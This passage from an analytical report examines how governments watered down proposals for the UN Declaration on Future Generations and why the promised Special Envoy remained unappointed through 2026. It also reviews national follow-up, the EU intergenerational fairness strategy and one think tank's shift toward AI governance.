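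| Include people born after 2100 | Plan and submission | No time limit, but no mention of later centuries (preamble) | Weakened |
| Cover existential and global catastrophic risks | Plan | Only "future global shocks, crises and challenges" (paragraph 27) | Absent |
| Appoint a Special Envoy | Submission | "Take note of the Secretary-General's proposal" (paragraph 32(a)) | Weakened |
| Mention the same risks in connection with the envoy | Plan | An envoy "to support the implementation of this Declaration" (paragraph 32(a)) | Absent |
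| Create a Forum for Future Generations | Submission | One "high-level plenary meeting" (paragraph 32(b)) | Weakened |
| Review governments' conduct periodically | Submission | One review, at that meeting (paragraph 32(b)) | Weakened |
| Publish a report every five years | Submission | One report, for that meeting (paragraph 32(c)) | Weakened |
| Set up national offices for future generations | Submission | A "whole-of-government approach to coordination" (paragraph 28) | Absent |
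| Build well-funded foresight capacity in the UN | Submission | "Anticipatory planning, foresight and futures literacy" (paragraph 31) | Adopted, without the funding |
| Set up a task force with civil society, business and universities | Submission | "Enhancing cooperation with stakeholders" (paragraph 29) | Absent |
| Apply fairness between generations at every level of governance | Submission | An observation that many legal systems promote it (preamble) | Weakened |
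| Build the Pact's principles into the 2030 Agenda | Submission | Governments reaffirm the Agenda (preamble) | Weakened |
| Make governance quicker to adapt to shocks | Submission | "More anticipatory, adaptive and responsive" (paragraph 24) | Adopted |
| Address the safety of very powerful AI | Plan | Standards that "uphold safety", with no separate treatment of advanced AI (Compact, objective 5) | Weakened |

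Governments mostly accepted the submission's least demanding requests, including a definition and language about foresight and adaptability. When it asked for a new body or a recurring duty, they refused or agreed to do something once. The institute's stated goal was to include existential risk in the Declaration. The idea is missing there, but it appears in the Pact's opening, where it is more prominent than it would have been as a line in an annex.

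### Why a match does not prove influence

The definition is the closest match, and its obvious common source is the Maastricht Principles, which Future of Climate Cooperation and the other endorsers quoted. The Principles describe future generations as those who "do not yet exist but will exist and who will inherit the Earth". Brandt and Wallace could have taken the definition directly from the Principles or from any government or group that had read them. The endorsers had also addressed their submission to the drafters of the Pact, who were running a separate negotiation.

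Other requests had been circulating at the UN for some time. The United Nations' policy brief of March 2023 proposed better use of foresight, a declaration and an intergovernmental forum, building on an earlier paper by Fiji and the Netherlands. Our Future Agenda (2022), a UN Foundation programme, had called for national representatives of future generations. Because so many parties asked for the same things, their inclusion in the final text is little evidence of any one party's influence.

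A rare phrase shared by the joint submission and the Declaration would be better evidence of influence. The submission's most distinctive phrase, "many centuries", does not appear in the Declaration. The institute's favourite term, "future-proof", was in the March and May drafts but not in July's. Even if it had stayed, it would have been weak evidence, because UN officials used it too.

Stronger proof of the institute's influence on the text would have to come from governments. According to IISD, delegations worked from a compilation of comments for the first reading in May, and the co-facilitators then revised the text to reflect what governments had written and said. If a delegation proposed wording that the institute had given it, and that wording entered the next draft, the institute would have a good claim to credit for it. The published drafts alone cannot show whether this happened,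 and much of the later bargaining took place in private.

### Verdicts on the outcome

Guterres told the Summit that the Pact would help multilateralism recover, and called the Compact the first "truly universal agreement" on governing AI. The UN Foundation's *Declaration on Future Generations* called the Declaration a "watershed moment". Guterres and the Foundation had both worked for what they were praising. A later opinion piece by Common Dreams (2025) defended the Summit with less reliance on the content of the texts. It argued that with wars continuing and Donald Trump back in the White House, it was hard to imagine governments reaching such a consensus a year later, which made the existing one "even more precious".

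Critics had been unhappy since the spring. *Declaration on Future Generations, Rev. 1* (2024) was subtitled "Far Below Expectations" and repeated a description of the Summit negotiations as the least participatory and transparent of any UN conference in 30 years. Surasky objected that the commitments were so general that their connection with future generations was unclear, and that keeping them would benefit people alive today just as much.

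Surasky was criticizing the August draft, but the criticism also applies to the adopted text, whose 13 commitments include universal health coverage, gender equality and good schools. A government could agree to all of them without considering the 22nd century. The criticism applies less well to the actions that follow, where governments promised to assess how policies would affect later generations. They can choose how to do this, and the only fixed date is the review in the session that opens in 2028.

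## The envoy, the Declaration and the institute after the Summit, October 2024 to December 2026

Governments had only taken note of the proposed Special Envoy, which left Guterres to decide whether to create the post. On 7 October 2024, two weeks after the Summit, Guy Ryder, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Policy, announced at a sustainability conference in Hamburg that Guterres would create it. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to hold the post. Tilbury (2026), in *Future Generations in Global Governance*, found the appointment still on hold in August, and there has been no sign of one since.

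### From Hamburg to "on hold"

Campaigners treated the Hamburg announcement as settling the matter. The World Federalist Movement had lobbied for the post, and its *UN Representative Guy Ryder announces in Hamburg that the Secretary-General will establish* took the announcement as a sign that Guterres was confident of enough support among governments. According to Tilbury, Gibraltar's former commissioner for future generations, Ryder had said that the appointment would come "in the coming weeks".

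The Stimson Center (2024), a think tank in Washington, reported that participants at roundtables in October 2024 discussed the envoy's role and worried that work on the Declaration was scattered and short of money. In November, the center's *Who Could Be the Special Envoy for Future Generations?* (2024) suggested that the envoy might represent future generations, help governments keep their commitments under the Declaration and support wider change at the UN. The envoy would need enough stature to rise above daily diplomatic quarrels. No official shortlist was circulating.

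Guterres had still not appointed the envoy in March 2025, when he said he would do so later that year, UN News reported. In May he asked governments to pay for the envoy's office. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) included $1,062,800 for it, about 0.03 per cent of a budget of $3.7 billion. The office would have five posts, three moved over from voluntary funding and two new.

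The Declaration only took note of the proposal for an envoy, and this affected how the UN Secretariat presented the envoy's office in the budget. The Secretariat listed extra money for other parts of the Pact, such as conflict prevention and digital cooperation, under "new and expanded mandates" and cited the resolution that governments had adopted. It put the envoy's office under "other changes", presumably because taking note of a proposal does not create a mandate. Governments could therefore refuse to fund the office without going back on anything they had decided.

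In June, a budget committee led by governments rejected the new envoy position, according to *How a Special Envoy for Future Generations Could Help Rescue UN80*, an October 2025 blog post by Adam Day of the United Nations University. Day did not identify the governments responsible or report their reasons. Also in June, attendees at a second Hamburg conference heard that the envoy was still a priority for Guterres. A revised budget in September still had a heading for the envoy's office, but according to Day the proposed budget no longer included the position.

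The United Nations keeps a public tracker of what it has done about each paragraph of the Declaration. Its only milestone for the envoy was to have terms of reference and budget proposals "ready for consideration when relevant" by 31 July 2025, and the tracker lists this as completed. The UN could meet the milestone even though governments had already turned down the money, because it required only documents and not an appointment.

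### Why the appointment stalled

According to the tracker, the UN's finances and "ongoing reform efforts" have delayed the appointment, which is on hold until governments take further decisions, including on UN80. Guterres launched UN80, a cost-cutting and reform programme, in March 2025.

The UN did have financial trouble. Governments owed it $760 million in contributions at the end of 2024, and by the end of April 2025 they had paid only half of that year's bill, the lowest share in seven years. In September Guterres cut his proposed budget for 2026 much further. The United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) proposed spending 15.1 per cent less than in 2025 and abolishing more than 2,000 posts, 18.8 per cent of the total. It would have been awkward to create a senior post at the same time.

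Still, lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because supporters of the envoy say that private donors are willing to pay. The UN has used voluntary funding for an envoy before. Guterres's Envoy on Technology took office in 2021. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024), a report by the committee that advises the General Assembly on spending, shows that the technology envoy's office had raised about $5.3 million in voluntary contributions by November 2024, including $1.8 million from the European Union and $1.5 million from an American foundation. When the Assembly wanted a permanent office for digital technology, the committee supported moving six of the technology envoy's posts onto the regular budget. Guterres could have tried the same route for the envoy for future generations. He may have been unwilling to go ahead after governments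 had refused, and the tracker's reference to their "further decisions" is consistent with this.

The Assembly set up a working group, co-chaired by Jamaica and New Zealand, to look at how the UN creates and reviews its mandates. On 31 March 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject, but Tilbury reported in August that nothing in this process had unblocked the appointment.

The UN does not list the change of Secretary-General among its reasons, though it matters now. BusinessGreen's *The next UN chief must put climate action at the heart* (2026), published on 3 December, already made demands of whoever succeeds Guterres. Guterres himself promised to appoint an envoy, but governments never asked for the post, so his successor could drop it without breaching the Declaration.

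### The arguments over the post

Supporters mostly argue that the Declaration needs someone responsible for seeing it carried out. On its first anniversary, the School of International Futures (SOIF) published an open letter, *A UN Champion for Future Generations Cannot Wait*, asking for an envoy to be appointed before the end of 2025. According to SOIF, more than 70 organisations and 150 individuals signed it. They included past and present future generations commissioners from Wales, who argued from experience that a government needs an institutional champion for the long term. The letter quotes the terms of reference, under which the envoy would help governments apply the Declaration, connect it with UN negotiations on other issues, and get the UN's own agencies to act on it.

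Day made the more ambitious case that the envoy could rescue UN80 itself. Governments had complained that the reform was opaque and had no purpose beyond saving money. An envoy could ask which kind of UN would best handle the largest risks over several generations, and start the reform from there. The envoy could also help governments choose among the thousands of tasks they have given the UN by estimating how cuts would affect later generations. Day's example was disaster response, where savings today may lead to much larger losses later. The envoy would also insist on consulting small countries and young people, who have little say in budget talks.

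Day also conceded that an envoy could not create money, make governments more ambitious or directly influence the budget negotiations that were driving UN80. These limits leave the argument rather weak. An adviser without a vote or a budget can give governments better information, but if they already disagree about which tasks to keep, they will probably go on defending the ones they care about. The narrower case in the open letter is more convincing, because helping willing governments carry out a text they have adopted does not require power over unwilling ones.

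The opponents have not published a case of their own, so their objections must be inferred from budget decisions and supporters' replies. The obvious objection is cost. The signatories of the open letter accepted that in a crisis the UN should never add staff or structures without a compelling reason, but replied that donors would pay for this one. That answers the objection only for the first few years. The technology envoy also began on voluntary funding, and within four years the Secretariat was asking governments to pay for six existing posts and ten new ones. A government that wants a smaller UN would therefore have good reason to object at the start.

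A second objection is that the UN can do the work without a new post. The Assembly's budget advisers took this view of other parts of the Pact in December 2024. They opposed 15 of the 22 posts that Guterres wanted for conflict prevention and repeatedly suggested relying on existing staff. The UN already has a Futures Lab Network, which trains its staff in foresight, and is setting up a network of officials responsible for future generations in its agencies. The tracker itself describes the envoy as a centre of leadership needed "at least until" the agenda is part of the UN's ordinary work, and an opponent could argue that the UN might as well make it ordinary work now. But officials who have other jobs, and no one senior to answer to on this subject, may do very little.

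Steven and Francuz had earlier worried about designing offices before deciding what they would do. The Declaration only partly resolves that worry, because its commitments are so broad that an envoy would still have to choose what to work on.

### What the Declaration has led to

Without an envoy, the work has fallen to officials and a few interested governments. Jamaica and the Netherlands, which had led the negotiations, convened a Group of Friends of Future Generations, an informal group of governments that support the cause. The Secretary-General's office planned a first meeting of the officials' network for early 2026. On 14 July 2026 the Assembly's President held an informal meeting to take stock of the whole Pact. All of this comes from Tilbury, who thinks such quiet arrangements may prove as important as an envoy but leaves open whether they are strong enough. Tilbury also signed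 the open letter, and so is assessing these arrangements as a supporter.

The Declaration has not been a major funding priority for the UN either. In its first costing of the Pact and its annexes, for 2025, the Secretariat asked for about $8.5 million: $5.2 million for the Pact, $3.3 million for the Global Digital Compact and nothing for the Declaration.

SOIF sees far more activity at national level. In its review of the first year, it credits the Declaration with having "catalysed action in more than 100 countries". Its examples include a futures caucus in Kenya's Senate, citizens' debates in Norway about how to use the national wealth, a movement for a "wellbeing economy" in Portugal, and the Generation Test in the Netherlands, which is meant to show how policies affect different generations.

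These initiatives are real, but it is doubtful that they owe much to the Declaration. SOIF also wrote that the Declaration was meant to recognise experiments "already under way" around the world. Wales passed its law on future generations in 2015, and Hungary, Malta and Gibraltar had official representatives for future generations before Ryder spoke in Hamburg. Before crediting the Declaration with a national measure, one would want to see a minister or parliament cite it as a reason. SOIF's first recommendation for the years ahead was to make sure that the commitments reach national ministries, which suggests that a year after the Summit many of the officials responsible for carrying them out had not heard of them.

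The European Union is the clearest case of a public authority acting on the texts. On 4 March 2026 the European Commission adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness and presented it as a contribution to the Pact. The Commission promised to use foresight and impact assessments when it makes policy, and to finish an index that tracks inequality between generations. Commissioner Glenn Micallef is responsible for the subject. Tilbury contrasts this speed with the lack of progress on the envoy.

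Much of the strategy nevertheless concerns people already alive. It covers housing, jobs, mental health and inheritance tax, and its "Youth Check" screens major proposals for their effects on young people. This blurs the Declaration's distinction between youth and future generations. Policymakers evidently find it easier to act for the young, who can be consulted and who vote or soon will.

Governments will review the Declaration in 2028. The Assembly's budget advisers also list a meeting of heads of state and government that year to review the whole Pact, and the Commission has timed a progress report on its own strategy for early 2028 to match. Tilbury warns that if the envoy is still on hold by then, governments will be reviewing an unfulfilled promise.

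### The institute turns to AI

The published signatories of the open letter do not include the Simon Institute, Seifert, Stauffer or Estier. Thomas Hale and Claudette Salinas Leyva, who had worked with Estier on the September 2023 memo, did sign. The missing signatures prove little, but by then the institute had narrowed its programme from catastrophic risks in general to frontier AI, the most capable systems in development. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave it $1.46 million in 2024 and classed the grant under AI risk. That is more than Guterres later requested for a year of the envoy's office, although the grant may have covered a longer period.

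The Summit's results make the change easy to understand, however much they influenced the institute's decision. Governments had agreed to principles and a 2028 meeting on future generations, but they had committed to creating two new bodies on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set out how these would work in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would have 40 experts, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance was planned for July 2026 in Geneva, where the institute is based. The Secretariat also wanted more of its digital staff in Geneva because many agencies that deal with technology are there.

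In 2022 the institute promised that after the Summit it would publish an evaluation of its work on *Our Common Agenda*. It does not appear to have done so. Such an evaluation could have identified the delegations the institute advised and the wording it gave them.
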